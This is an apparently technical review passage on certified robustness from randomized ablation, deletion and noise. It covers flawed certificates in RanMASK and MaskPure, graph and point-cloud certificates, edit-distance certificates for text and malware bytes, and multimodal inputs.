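Zeng and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by drawing 200 random sets of word positions. For each set, they generated 10,000 masked copies, kept those that showed at least one of the chosen words, and measured the share of these classified as A. They then averaged over the 200 sets. The result was almost identical to $p_A$ on both of their datasets, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a statistical distance) below 0.000025. They concluded that $p_A$ approximates $\beta$ well and used it in all their certificates.

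But the average equals $p_A$ for every classifier, so the measurement only confirms an identity and gives no information about the worst set of words, which a certificate must cover. With $\beta = p_A$, the condition becomes $p_A(1 - \Delta(\rho)) > \tfrac{1}{2}$, which assumes the most favourable possible arrangement of votes. On average, this condition describes an attacker who picks words at random.

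A simple example shows how RanMASK's formula fails. Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy keeps one of them. The base classifier labels 60 of these words "positive" and 40 "negative". If an attacker changes 12 words, $\Delta(12)$ is 0.12, and the formula gives $0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.528$, so it certifies the text as positive. But if the attacker changes 12 of the 60 positive words into negative ones, 48 positive votes remain and the label flips. The formula would certify up to 16 changes, but the true limit is 9, which matches the counting bound.

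Zeng and colleagues also give an intuitive reason to expect a small $\beta$. They found that masking a few words of an adversarial text often restores the correct label, so a copy that shows only some of the changed words may not fool the classifier. That may well be true, but it concerns the votes on the altered text, while their $\beta$ describes the votes on the original text. The observation is an argument about the last term in the exact equation, which their proof discards, as Levine and Feizi's does.

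A second mistake also inflates their published radii. The printed algorithm raises the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. This would explain some results that are otherwise impossible. For example, with 40% of the words masked, the paper reports a median certificate of one word on news articles. But a changed word would be visible in 60% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could not certify a one-word change.

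Together, the two errors noticeably affect the reported certificate. For a news article of average length, 43 words, with four words kept, a reported certificate of five words corresponds to a vote share between about 75% and 84%. For nearly all of that range, the counting bound certifies three words.

The same approximation appears in *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024), a later defence that masks random words and has a language model fill the gaps before classification. The paper uses RanMASK's theorem and also sets $\beta$ to roughly $p_A$. It reports a median certificate of one word with only 10% of the words masked, even though a changed word would remain visible in 90% of the copies. Neither paper's certificates are valid against an attacker who chooses which words to change.

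### Copies that survive a changed pixel

The second replacement in the proof matters much more. It counts every copy that shows a changed pixel as lost to A, even if the other 44 visible pixels are unchanged. But a network trained to recognise digits from scattered pixels may often give the same answer when one of them is wrong.

Suppose we could prove this for individual copies. Call a vote for A *firm* if the copy would keep that label whatever new value any one of its visible elements took, and let $r_A$ be the share of all copies with firm votes for A. An attacker can change a firm vote only if the copy shows at least two changed elements. The probability that a random copy does so is

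$$\Delta_2(\rho) = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k} + \rho\binom{d-\rho}{k-1}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

The first term in the numerator counts the copies that show none of the changed elements, and the second counts those that show exactly one. After the attack, A still has at least $r_A - \Delta_2(\rho)$ of the votes. The prediction is safe if

$$r_A - \Delta_2(\rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same argument works for votes that withstand two visible changes if we use the probability of three or more hits. The table shows the effect for MNIST digits with 45 pixels kept. The last column uses the handwritten 7's vote share and assumes all of those votes are firm.

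| Visible changes each vote withstands | Largest possible radius | Radius at a share of 0.912 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 24 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 |

When $k$ is small compared with $d$, the largest possible radius rises from about $0.69\,d/k$ to about $1.68\,d/k$ if every vote withstands one change. Each further change that the votes withstand adds roughly another $d/k$.

This helps even when some votes are not firm. The ordinary count certifies nine changed pixels only if the vote share is above 91.4%. A share of just over 59% is enough if those votes are firm, because only 9% of the copies show two or more of the nine pixels.

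The attack result fits this picture well. With 31 changed pixels, 15% of the copies show none of them, 30% exactly one and 54% at least two. If the base classifier always withstood one changed pixel but never two or more, the correct label would keep about 46% of the votes, close to the point where it loses. Other patterns could produce the same total, and a stronger attack might succeed with fewer pixels. Still, the result suggests that modest robustness in the base classifier could account for most of the gap.

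Proving that votes are firm takes a lot of computation. An MNIST pixel has 256 possible shades, so a copy with 45 visible pixels has 45 × 255 = 11,475 single-pixel variants. Checking all of them for 10,000 copies would take about 115 million runs of the base classifier for one digit. That is conceivable for a small network, but checking pairs of pixels would take more than 60 million runs for each copy. This approach is impractical for colour pictures because a single pixel can take nearly 17 million colours. They would need a base classifier whose robustness follows from its design or from a separate proof.

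### Using the structure of the model

Certificates that use some knowledge of the model besides its votes are often called *gray-box* certificates. Scholten and colleagues developed one for graph networks. These networks label a node by passing messages along the graph's links, so a changed node can affect that node's label only if its message reaches it.

Message-interception smoothing hides the features of random nodes and also deletes random links. A changed node is harmless in any copy that hides it or deletes a link from every path between it and the target node. This makes $\Delta$ smaller for nodes farther away. In one setting, each node is hidden with probability 0.794 and each link is deleted with probability 0.31. A message from a neighbour whose only path to the target is a single link reaches the target in $0.206 \times 0.69$, or 14.2%, of the copies. For a node two links away,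 with only one path, the figure is 9.8%.

These probabilities considerably change the largest possible radius. Hiding nodes at this rate without deleting links limits the certificate to at most 3 changed nodes. Deleting links as well raises the limit to 4 for direct neighbours and 6 for nodes two links away. The exact probability that a message arrives is hard to compute when there are many paths, so Scholten and colleagues treat the paths as independent. This can only overestimate the probability, so the certificate remains valid.

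Knowing the links also makes it possible to strengthen the guarantee by removing some of them before classification. On a citation graph of 2,810 papers, removing about 8% of the links left accuracy at 80% and significantly raised certified robustness against changes to nodes two links away, because fewer paths remained. The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes nodes only after the links are removed and cannot add links.

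Message interception reduces the number of copies that the attacker can influence, but it keeps the assumption that a single arriving message flips the vote, so the second source of looseness remains. Message interception has no direct counterpart in an ordinary image network, where every visible pixel can usually influence the label.

Some other gray-box certificates use information about a model's gradients, and others use the fact that certain models give the same answer for a rotated or shifted input. *Collective certificates* cover many nodes of a graph at once, and they give stronger guarantees because one attacker cannot be close to all of those nodes. Chen and colleagues suggest assuming a limit on how fast the base model's output can change with its input (a Lipschitz condition), but they leave this to future work.

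Scholten and colleagues separately introduced hierarchical smoothing, a different kind of improvement that treats the classifier as a black box and assumes a weaker attacker. It selects random pixels as ablation does, but adds Gaussian noise to them instead of hiding them, and marks the selected pixels in an extra input channel. The attacker may change at most $\rho$ pixels, and the combined size of the changes, measured as straight-line distance, must stay below a limit $\epsilon$.

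If every changed pixel has noise on it, the copies of the original and altered pictures are similar but not identical. The certificate first subtracts $\Delta(\rho)$ from the vote share, as in ablation. It then applies Cohen and colleagues' argument for Gaussian noise to the remaining votes, which reduces them further. The guarantee is therefore weaker than ablation's for the same vote share and selection rate.

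For example, suppose the method selects each pixel with probability 0.85 and the winning label has 95% of the votes. Ablation would certify the prediction against any change to three pixels, because $0.95 - 0.386 = 0.564$. Hierarchical smoothing certifies the prediction only if the combined change is smaller than about half the standard deviation of the noise.

With hierarchical smoothing, the base classifier sees noisy pixels where ablation would show it nothing, so it can label more copies correctly. Scholten and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against changes to three pixels with a combined size of at most 0.35. Ablation gave strong certified accuracy but lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, while adding noise to every pixel had the opposite effect. Hierarchical smoothing gave better combinations of the two accuracies than either method. But these certificates cover a much narrower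 attack than the one in the MNIST test, because fully repainting three colour pixels can amount to a change of size 3 when colour values run from 0 to 1.

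## Is it better to remove inputs or to replace them with random values?

An ablated copy has a "no information" symbol in every hidden position, so the base classifier can distinguish the real elements. Lee and colleagues use random values instead. Each element keeps its value with probability $1-q$ and otherwise takes one of the other possible values, all equally likely. The real pixels of a photograph are scattered among randomly coloured ones, and nothing marks them as real. Every copy is an ordinary input, so the base classifier needs no extra symbol.

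The evidence seems contradictory. A 2025 theorem favours replacing inputs, but removing them works much better in experiments on images.

### Certifying a vote over random values

The certificate again comes from finding the worst base classifier with the observed vote share. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel from black to white in a greyscale image with 256 shades, and $q = 0.9$. The copies fall into three groups according to their shade at that pixel.

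| Shade at the changed pixel | Chance, original image | Chance, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.1000 | 0.0035 |
| Any shade except black and white | 0.8965 | 0.8965 |
| White | 0.0035 | 0.1000 |

The worst base classifier gives the winning label A to the black copies first, because they make up 10% of the original vote but only 0.35% of the vote after the attack. Its other votes for A come from the middle group, which has the same weight in both votes. A keeps a majority after the attack if $0.0035 + (p_A - 0.1) > 0.5$, which requires an original vote share above 0.5965. Hiding each pixel with the same probability requires a share above 0.6.

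When the attacker changes $\rho$ pixels, each changed pixel that has its original shade in the copy multiplies the likelihood ratio (the copy's probability under the original image divided by its probability under the attacked one) by about 28. Each one that has the attacker's shade divides the ratio by the same factor, and any other shade leaves it unchanged. The ratio therefore depends only on the number of changed pixels with the original shade minus the number with the attacker's shade. This difference runs from $-\rho$ to $\rho$, so there are $2\rho + 1$ groups of copies to sort.

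Lee and colleagues originally used far more groups, up to $(d+1)^2$, because they counted how many elements of the whole copy differed from the original and how many differed from the attacked input. They also needed exact arithmetic with very large integers, because the probabilities were too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. For ImageNet images, the calculation took about four days for each combination of $q$ and $\rho$, but the result could be reused for any image and any network.

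Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoided this slow computation. An unchanged element has the same chance of showing any given value under both inputs, so it cancels out of the ratio and only the $\rho$ changed elements matter. Their method gives the same ImageNet certificates in 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the network. Jia and colleagues' tightness theorem shows that no proof based only on the vote shares can improve the certificate for hiding, although Bojchevski and colleagues describe that certificate as looser than theirs.

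### A theorem that favours replacement

Chen and colleagues prove that replacement certifies at least as large a radius as hiding for the same vote share, decision threshold and $q$. The theorem requires $q \le 1 - 1/v$, where $v$ is the number of values an element can take. Above that level, an element would be less likely to keep its original value than to take any particular wrong one.

The table compares the vote shares that the two methods need for a majority after the attack, with 256 values and $q = 0.9$.

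| Changed elements $\rho$ | Share needed with hiding | Share needed with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.596 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 0.949 |
| 7 | no share is enough | 0.987 |
| 10 | no share is enough | 0.991 |

The difference is small until hiding reaches its largest possible radius. Replacement has no such limit, because a random value can match the attacker's, so the original input can produce every copy that the attacked input can. The original rarely produces copies that contain the attacker's values, but if A has nearly all the votes, it must win many of those copies too.

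When pixels are replaced with random values, an exactly unanimous vote gives an unlimited certified radius, but no useful classifier produces one. Every possible image is a possible copy of the original, so the base classifier would have to give label A to every image. When pixels are hidden instead, a unanimous vote only requires the classifier to be right about every ablated copy of one image.

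Replacement's advantage also shrinks as the number of possible values grows, because the attacker's value then turns up less often by chance. For one change and $q$ of at least one half, the required share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) - \frac{q}{v-1}.$$

The first two terms together are the vote share needed when inputs are hidden. The last term is 0.0035 for 256 shades at $q = 0.9$, but 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that the two certificates become equal as $v$ tends to infinity, for any vote share below 1.

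The proof of the main inequality turns a hidden copy into a replaced one. It first fills every hidden position with a value drawn at random from all $v$ possibilities. It then overwrites each visible element in the same way with probability $\frac{q}{(v-1)(1-q)}$. The second step is needed because a random draw sometimes restores the original value. The result has the same distribution as a replaced copy, and the procedure never uses the original input.

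Any base classifier for replaced copies therefore also works on hidden copies, with the same vote shares, if we run this procedure first. The certificate for hiding has to hold for all of these classifiers, including the worst one, and also for classifiers that use the locations of the hidden values, so it cannot be larger than the certificate for replacement.

### The same effect with Gaussian noise

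Lee and colleagues had already found that discarding information can enlarge a certificate. Their example uses black-and-white images, where each pixel is 0 or 1. If we add Gaussian noise to each pixel and then round to the nearer of 0 and 1, some pixels flip at random, which is the same as replacing pixels with random values when only two values are possible.

We can certify a classifier of these rounded images in two ways. We can treat the rounding as part of the classifier and use Cohen and colleagues' certificate for Gaussian noise. Flipping $\rho$ pixels moves an image by a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{\rho}$, so a Gaussian radius of 2 covers four flips. We can also use the certificate for replacement, which is always at least as large because it does not have to cover classifiers that use the noisy pixel values before rounding.

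On MNIST digits converted to black and white, the same network had an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels with the replacement certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one. A network trained and certified with unrounded Gaussian noise reached 2.38.

A black-and-white digit image has 784 pixels, so there are only 784 ways to flip one pixel and about 307,000 ways to flip two, few enough to test them all. Lee and colleagues did this and found that 95.4% of the test digits were classified correctly under every one-pixel attack, while the certificate guaranteed this for 92.1%. For two-pixel attacks, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificate for replacing pixels, like the one for removing them, quickly becomes too conservative as the number of changed pixels grows.

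### Experiments on images favour hiding

Levine and Feizi compared their best median certified radii with those Lee and colleagues reported in 2019. On MNIST the median was 8 pixels with hiding and 4 with replacement. On ImageNet it was 16 with hiding and 1 with replacement.

The ImageNet comparison understates the difference, because Lee and colleagues count each colour value as a separate element, so their median of 1 does not cover a change to all the colour values of one pixel. The MNIST comparison does not have this problem, although Lee and colleagues used black-and-white digits and Levine and Feizi used greyscale ones. The theorem's advantage for replacement should be largest when pixels have only two possible values, yet hiding still did twice as well.

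Jia and colleagues made the methods comparable in 2020 by converting every radius to whole pixels. Changing $\rho$ colour pixels can change up to $3\rho$ colour values, so replacement needs a radius of $3\rho$ values, and Gaussian noise needs a straight-line radius of $\sqrt{3\rho}$ when colour values lie between 0 and 1. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images from each dataset, using the majority condition for hiding.

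| Dataset and method | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hiding | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet, replacement | 33.8% | 19.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 22.6% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, hiding | 70.4% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, replacement | 18.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
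| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

The tuning favoured the two noise methods. Jia and colleagues tried five noise levels for each and reported the best result at each number of pixels, but they used a single value of $k$ per dataset for hiding.

The 0% for Gaussian noise at five pixels on ImageNet is partly a result of the set-up. Covering five pixels takes a radius of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, but at the strongest noise tested, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify only about 3.81. More noise or more samples might have raised the figure above zero, but it would probably have stayed low, given the 8.8% at four pixels.

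Counting colour values separately also puts replacement at a disadvantage here, since repainting one pixel counts as three changes, but this explains only part of the gap. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues certified 23.4% of images against changes to five colour values. Even if those counted as five whole pixels, the 58.6% certified by hiding would be two and a half times as high.

### What the base classifier can tell

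The theorem compares the two methods at the same vote share, but in practice their vote shares differ. Chen and colleagues point out that replacement can give a smaller radius if its vote share is lower. Removal shows the network which pixels are real, whereas with replacement the network must infer this from the picture or classify using a mixture of real and false pixels.

Levine and Feizi estimated how much this knowledge helps by calculating the *mutual information* between a copy and the original, which is the average number of bits of information the copy contains about the original. They used ImageNet-sized images and counted each colour value separately, so $d = 150{,}528$ and $v = 256$. For a fair comparison, they set both methods to certify one change at the same vote share, 0.596. Replacement can then keep 10% of the values on average, and hiding can keep 14,521, or 9.6%.

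With hiding, each visible value reveals all of its 8 bits, so a copy reveals

$$14{,}521 \times 8 = 116{,}168 \text{ bits}.$$

With replacement, a copy reveals

$$d\left(\log_2 v + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) + q\log_2\frac{q}{v-1}\right) \approx 50{,}590 \text{ bits},$$

or about 0.336 bits per colour value. If we knew which values were real, the 10% that remain would give 0.8 bits per value on average. A replaced value would add another 0.005, because it at least rules out one possibility for the original. But we do not know which values are real, and that uncertainty costs 0.469 bits per value, more than half of the total.

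The calculation assumes that every possible picture is equally likely, so that each colour value is independent of the rest. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that this is not true of image classification. In a real photograph, a random colour often stands out from its surroundings, so a network can identify some of the false pixels. Neighbouring real pixels also repeat much of the same information, so each visible pixel adds less than 8 bits. The calculation also measures information about the whole picture, while a classifier only needs the label. The ratio of 2.3 between the two totals therefore cannot be used to predict how much accuracy replacement loses.

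Chen and colleagues' proof gives a more general argument that does not depend on the data. Anyone who has a hidden copy can turn it into a replaced one at the same $q$, but they can't reliably reverse the change, because the positions of the real elements are lost. The best possible classifier of hidden copies is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible classifier of replaced copies. Marking the hidden positions explains both the theorem and the experiments, because it lets a good classifier win more votes but also makes the worst case worse for any given number of votes.

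This explanation also fits Levine and Feizi's finding that filling hidden pixels with the average shade reduced performance only slightly. The network could still recognise that shade as a sign that a pixel was hidden, but with random shades it has no such clue.

### When replacement can compete

The advantage of hiding inputs over replacing them with random values varies. For black-and-white digits, we can repeat the information calculation at two vote shares, again treating all images as equally likely.

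| Changed pixels | Vote share | Replacement: pixels flipped | Replacement: bits revealed | Hiding: pixels kept | Hiding: bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.868 | 40% | 23 | 43 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 20% | 218 | 122 | 122 |

At the lower share, which is close to what Levine and Feizi's network achieved, hiding reveals almost twice as much as replacement. Near unanimity, replacement reveals more, because hiding is approaching its largest possible radius and certifying each further change requires hiding many more pixels. Replacement is therefore most promising when elements have few possible values and the base classifier remains almost unanimous despite the noise.

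Bojchevski and colleagues found that hiding entries and randomly flipping them worked about equally well on binary data. They classified papers in a citation graph, where a row of zeros and ones records which words each paper contains, and the attacker could change these entries. Flipping 10% of the entries gave an average certified radius of 2.03, and keeping 20% while hiding the rest gave 2.01. When 20% of the entries are kept, hiding cannot certify more than three changes.

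Both results are poor because the data are *sparse*: nearly all the entries are 0s. Flipping even a small percentage of them creates so many false 1s that the real 1s are hard to find. Links between papers are also sparse. In a graph of 2,810 papers, flipping 1% of the possible links would add about 28 random links per paper, while the average paper has six real links.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore turn zeros into ones with a low probability and ones into zeros with a high probability. The certificate then has separate limits for the entries an attacker adds and deletes. The table gives the average certified radius for each kind of change when the attacker makes only that kind.

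| Chance of flipping a zero | Chance of flipping a one | Deleted ones | Added ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

In the last row, the noise only deletes 1s, so certificates against additions have a limit like the one for hiding. If an added 1 remains in a noisy copy, that copy cannot have come from the original input. The noise deletes all $\rho$ added 1s with probability $0.8^\rho$, which is 0.512 for three additions and 0.410 for four, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most three. Certificates against deletions do not have this limit, because the original can produce every copy that the attacked input can.

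## What changes when an attacker can add or delete points?

Every certificate so far applies to inputs with a fixed number of elements, $d$. That suits photographs but not laser scans, which describe an object as a *point cloud*, a set of points in space with no fixed order or number. An attacker can add or delete points as well as move them. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) gave the first certificate that covers all three kinds of change.

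PointGuard classifies random subsets of $k$ points and takes a vote over the results. It needs no symbol for hidden points, because a subset of a point cloud is a smaller point cloud. PointNet, a common network for such data, computes features for each point and takes the maximum of each feature over all points, so the order of the points does not matter.

Liu and colleagues measure an attack by its *perturbation size*. If the cloud has $d$ points before the attack and $t$ points after it, and $s$ points are in both versions, then the size is

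$$\rho = \max(d, t) - s.$$

Moving a point counts as one change, even though it amounts to deleting one point and adding another, so an attack that moves five points and adds two has size seven.

### Counting votes when the total changes

The example of keeping two of six elements also applies to a six-point cloud. Of its 15 two-point subsets, 13 vote for A and two for B. If an attacker adds a seventh point, the original 15 subsets remain and keep their labels, but six new ones appear. Even if all six vote for B, A wins 13 to 8. Adding two points instead of one creates 13 new subsets, and A could lose 13 to 15.

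Deleting a point removes five subsets and creates none. At worst, all five had voted for A, which still wins 8 to 2. After two deletions, A still leads by at least 4 to 2, but a third could make it lose. So this vote guarantees the label against one modified point, one added point or two deleted points.

For the general case it is easier to count votes than vote shares, because the total changes with the attack. The original cloud has $\binom{d}{k}$ subsets, the attacked cloud has $\binom{t}{k}$, and $\binom{s}{k}$ subsets belong to both. At worst, every subset that disappears had voted for A and every new one votes for B. A stays ahead if

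$$p_A\binom{d}{k} - \left[\binom{d}{k} - \binom{s}{k}\right] > p_B\binom{d}{k} + \left[\binom{t}{k} - \binom{s}{k}\right].$$

Dividing by $\binom{d}{k}$ gives Liu and colleagues' condition,

$$p_A - p_B > 1 + \frac{\binom{t}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} - 2\,\frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

If the attacker only modifies points, then $t = d$ and $s = d - \rho$, and we get back the margin condition for images, $p_A - p_B > 2\Delta(\rho)$. If the attacker only adds points, all the original ones survive, so $s = d$ and $t = d + \rho$:

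$$p_A - p_B > \frac{\binom{d+\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} - 1.$$

If the attacker only deletes points, $s$ and $t$ are both $d - \rho$, and the condition is

$$p_A - p_B > \Delta(\rho).$$

The factor of two is gone because a deletion can take votes from A but cannot give any to B.

The table shows what these conditions allow for a cloud of 2,048 points with 16 kept.

| Lead of A over the runner-up | Modified points | Added points | Deleted points |
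|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| 80 percentage points | 64 | 76 | 195 |
| 100 percentage points (unanimous) | 86 | 90 | 2,032 |

If the classifier labels every 16-point subset A, an attacker cannot change the prediction by deleting points as long as at least 16 remain, because the classifier already labels every remaining subset A. But a real classifier is unlikely to give every subset the same label. For example, 16 points from one corner of a table top could belong to many objects, and an attacker who can delete 2,032 points can leave only those 16.

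The number of sampled votes also matters more for deletions than it did for changed pixels. With Liu and colleagues' settings of 10,000 votes, 40 possible labels and $\alpha = 0.0001$, a unanimous sample certifies robustness to up to 634 deletions. Ten times as many votes would raise this to about 820. The limits of 86 modified points and 90 added points are the same with 10,000 votes as with an exact count.

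An attacker who can add, delete and modify points does no better than one who only modifies them, because a modification both destroys and creates subsets but counts as a single change. Liu and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight, using the same kind of worst-case base classifier as for images.

### Results on three-dimensional shapes

In 2021, Liu and colleagues ran their main test on ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-designed shapes in 40 categories, with 2,048 points per shape. With 16 points kept, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against 30 modified points. A shape can be certified against that many changes only if the correct label leads by 42 percentage points. An attack that modified 30 points reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%.

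Gaussian smoothing also scored 0%, but the set-up made this unavoidable. The shapes fit inside a cube with sides of length 2, so an attacker can move one point by up to $2\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5. At the noise level used, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a straight-line distance of less than 1.6, which does not cover that move.

For deletions, Liu and colleagues compared PointGuard with DUP-Net, an empirical defence that removes outlying points, fills in the cloud and then classifies it.

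| Deleted points | DUP-Net, accuracy under one attack | PointGuard, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| 150 | 57.7% | 53.5% |

DUP-Net's figures are for a single attack, so a guarantee lowers accuracy by at most about four percentage points here. The undefended network's accuracy under a deletion attack was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing deletion attacks are weak, though the network may also be robust to missing points because each surface has so many.

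As with images, keeping fewer points lowered accuracy but made the classifier robust to larger attacks. The certificate can cover at most 169 modified points when 8 points are kept, 86 when 16 are kept and 43 when 32 are kept. Certified accuracy again rose substantially when the network was trained on random subsets.

PointGuard gives no protection against an attacker who shifts every point slightly, because that counts as modifying all 2,048 points. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) address this attack in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*. They note that PointCert, which came after PointGuard and votes over sub-clouds formed by hashing, does not protect against it either. They divide each cloud into 32 overlapping groups of points that play similar roles in the overall shape, and vote over those groups. They report certificates for total movements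 of up to 0.12 in L2 norm, or about 0.004 per point if the movement is spread evenly over 1,024 points.

However, their theorem only limits how many points switch groups. The attack also shifts the points inside every group, and the theorem as stated has no condition ensuring that the base classifier's label stays the same after that shift. So unlike PointGuard's guarantee, this one does not hold for an arbitrary network.

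### Insertions and deletions in a sequence

Texts and computer files also vary in length, but their elements have an order. Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts all the others, so comparing texts position by position could count every word as changed. The natural measure is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

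*RS-Del* certifies robustness in edit distance by deleting each element of a sequence independently with probability $q$ and closing the gaps. The resulting copies do not show where the deletions were, so a sequence with an inserted element can produce the same copies as the original. Random deletion alone is enough to certify against insertions, deletions and substitutions.

The proof uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of elements that appear in both sequences in the same order, instead of the set of common points. If this subsequence has $\ell$ elements, a copy of the original contains only elements from it when all the other $d - \ell$ elements are deleted, which has probability $q^{d-\ell}$. This probability replaces the ratio $\binom{s}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$ in PointGuard's condition.

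An attacked sequence with $t$ elements must lose $t - d$ more elements than the original to produce a given common copy, so it produces that copy $q^{t-d}$ times as often. The ratio $\binom{t}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$ therefore becomes $q^{-(t-d)}$, and each condition for point clouds has a counterpart for sequences.

| Attack | Lead needed with $k$ points kept | Lead needed with deletion probability $q$ |
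|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ modifications | $2\left(1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}/\binom{d}{k}\right)$ | $2(1 - q^{\rho})$ |
| $\rho$ additions | $\binom{d+\rho}{k}/\binom{d}{k} - 1$ | $q^{-\rho} - 1$ |
| $\rho$ deletions | $1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}/\binom{d}{k}$ | $1 - q^{\rho}$ |

The conditions in the last column come from *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method from two labels to any number. Both papers count the edits that turn the attacked sequence back into the original, so in their tables of radii the insertion row applies to an attacker who deletes elements, and the deletion row to one who inserts them. As before, an attacker who can mix all three kinds of edit does no better than one who only substitutes.

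Unlike PointGuard's, this certificate is not tight. Deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" leaves the same text, so the base classifier must give it the same label both times, but the proof allows the two copies to have different labels. *RS-Del* describes the exact worst case for sequences as intractable because the set of sequences within a given edit distance has a complicated structure.

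*RS-Del* tests the method on malware detection, where the elements are the bytes of a program file. The undefended detector correctly classified 98.9% of the files in one collection. The table adds the largest possible radius to the published results.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
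| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The detector loses little accuracy when given only one byte in 200, and for most files the deletion rate alone limits the radius. A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but it can matter in practice because small edits could evade most of the rules in a widely used detection set. In a sample of files checked with those rules, 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes.

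Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy. At the same deletion rate, the method had higher certified accuracy than Levine and Feizi's ablation at every radius. Both methods require the same vote share to certify a given number of substitutions, so the advantage must come from the base classifier being more accurate on shortened files than on masked ones.

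Texts have far fewer elements, so the certified radii are small. In a test of detecting unreliable news, Huang and colleagues' classifier labelled 92.1% of articles correctly with 95% of the words deleted, compared with 94.2% without a defence. The median certified radius was 8 words. For news items averaging 38 words, with 80% of the words deleted, the median radius was 2 words.

### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

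A fixed deletion rate is a poor fit for long texts. Deleting 90% of the words limits the radius to 6 substitutions or insertions, whether the text has 50 words or 500, although a long text could usually lose more than 90% and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length, so that beyond a minimum length about the same number of words remains in each copy. PointGuard has this property automatically because it always keeps $k$ points.

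An attacker who inserts a word now also changes the deletion rate for every other word. This changes the probability of each copy that both texts can produce, by a factor that depends on the number of words in the copy. To find the worst case, the proof sorts these common copies by length and assigns A's votes first to those whose probability falls most. The certificate checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total. It is valid even though the system sets the rate separately for each input, because the rate depends only on length and the proof covers every length the attacker could produce.

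Across four text collections, adapting the rate raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts.

A simpler approach is enough if the attacker can only append words. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pads every text to the same length with a special token, so appending a word just replaces one padding token. Padding does not help with a word inserted in the middle, because all the words after it still shift.

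### Inputs of several kinds

Some models combine different kinds of data, such as the pictures and sound of a video. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, draw a separate random subset from each kind. If the input has $d_i$ elements of kind $i$, and the defence keeps $k_i$ of them while the attacker modifies $\rho_i$, the subsets avoid all the modified elements with probability

$$\prod_i \frac{\binom{d_i - \rho_i}{k_i}}{\binom{d_i}{k_i}}.$$

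The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the overlap probability is one minus their product. Additions and deletions work as in PointGuard, with a product replacing each binomial coefficient.

Separate draws let the defence keep a different share of each kind of element. In a test of emotion recognition from video, each clip had 108 images and 79,380 audio samples, of which Wang and colleagues kept 5 images and 1,000 audio samples. They compared this with ordinary ablation, which draws from one combined list, and kept 3,000 elements in that case so that accuracy without an attack would be similar. On average, about 4 of these are images. If an attacker modifies 8 images and 8 audio samples, the overlap probability is 39% with separate draws and 46% with the combined list.

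The reported difference is much larger. Against this attack, separate draws certified more than 40% of the clips and the combined list certified none. But Wang and colleagues took only 100 votes per clip, and at their confidence level, even 100 unanimous votes can only establish that the true vote share is at least 0.93. The combined list needed 0.96, so it could not have certified any clips with any classifier. Separate draws reduce the overlap, but a test with more votes would probably show a smaller advantage for them.

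The same shortage of votes affects the comparison of attacks. With 10 changes to each kind of data, certified accuracy was above 60% for deletions, above 40% for additions and zero for modifications. This order agrees with the theory, but 100 votes were too few to certify any clip against 10 modifications.

Classifying separate subsets can fail badly when the label depends on a combination of details. Delattre and colleagues tested this on about 100 memes whose picture and caption each seem harmless but are hateful together. Their safety detector flagged all of them when given the whole input. When given copies that kept a random half of the words and half of the picture, it flagged an average of 12% of the copies, and none of the memes could be certified. Keeping the whole picture and 20% of the words, or all the words and 20% of the picture, also certified none.

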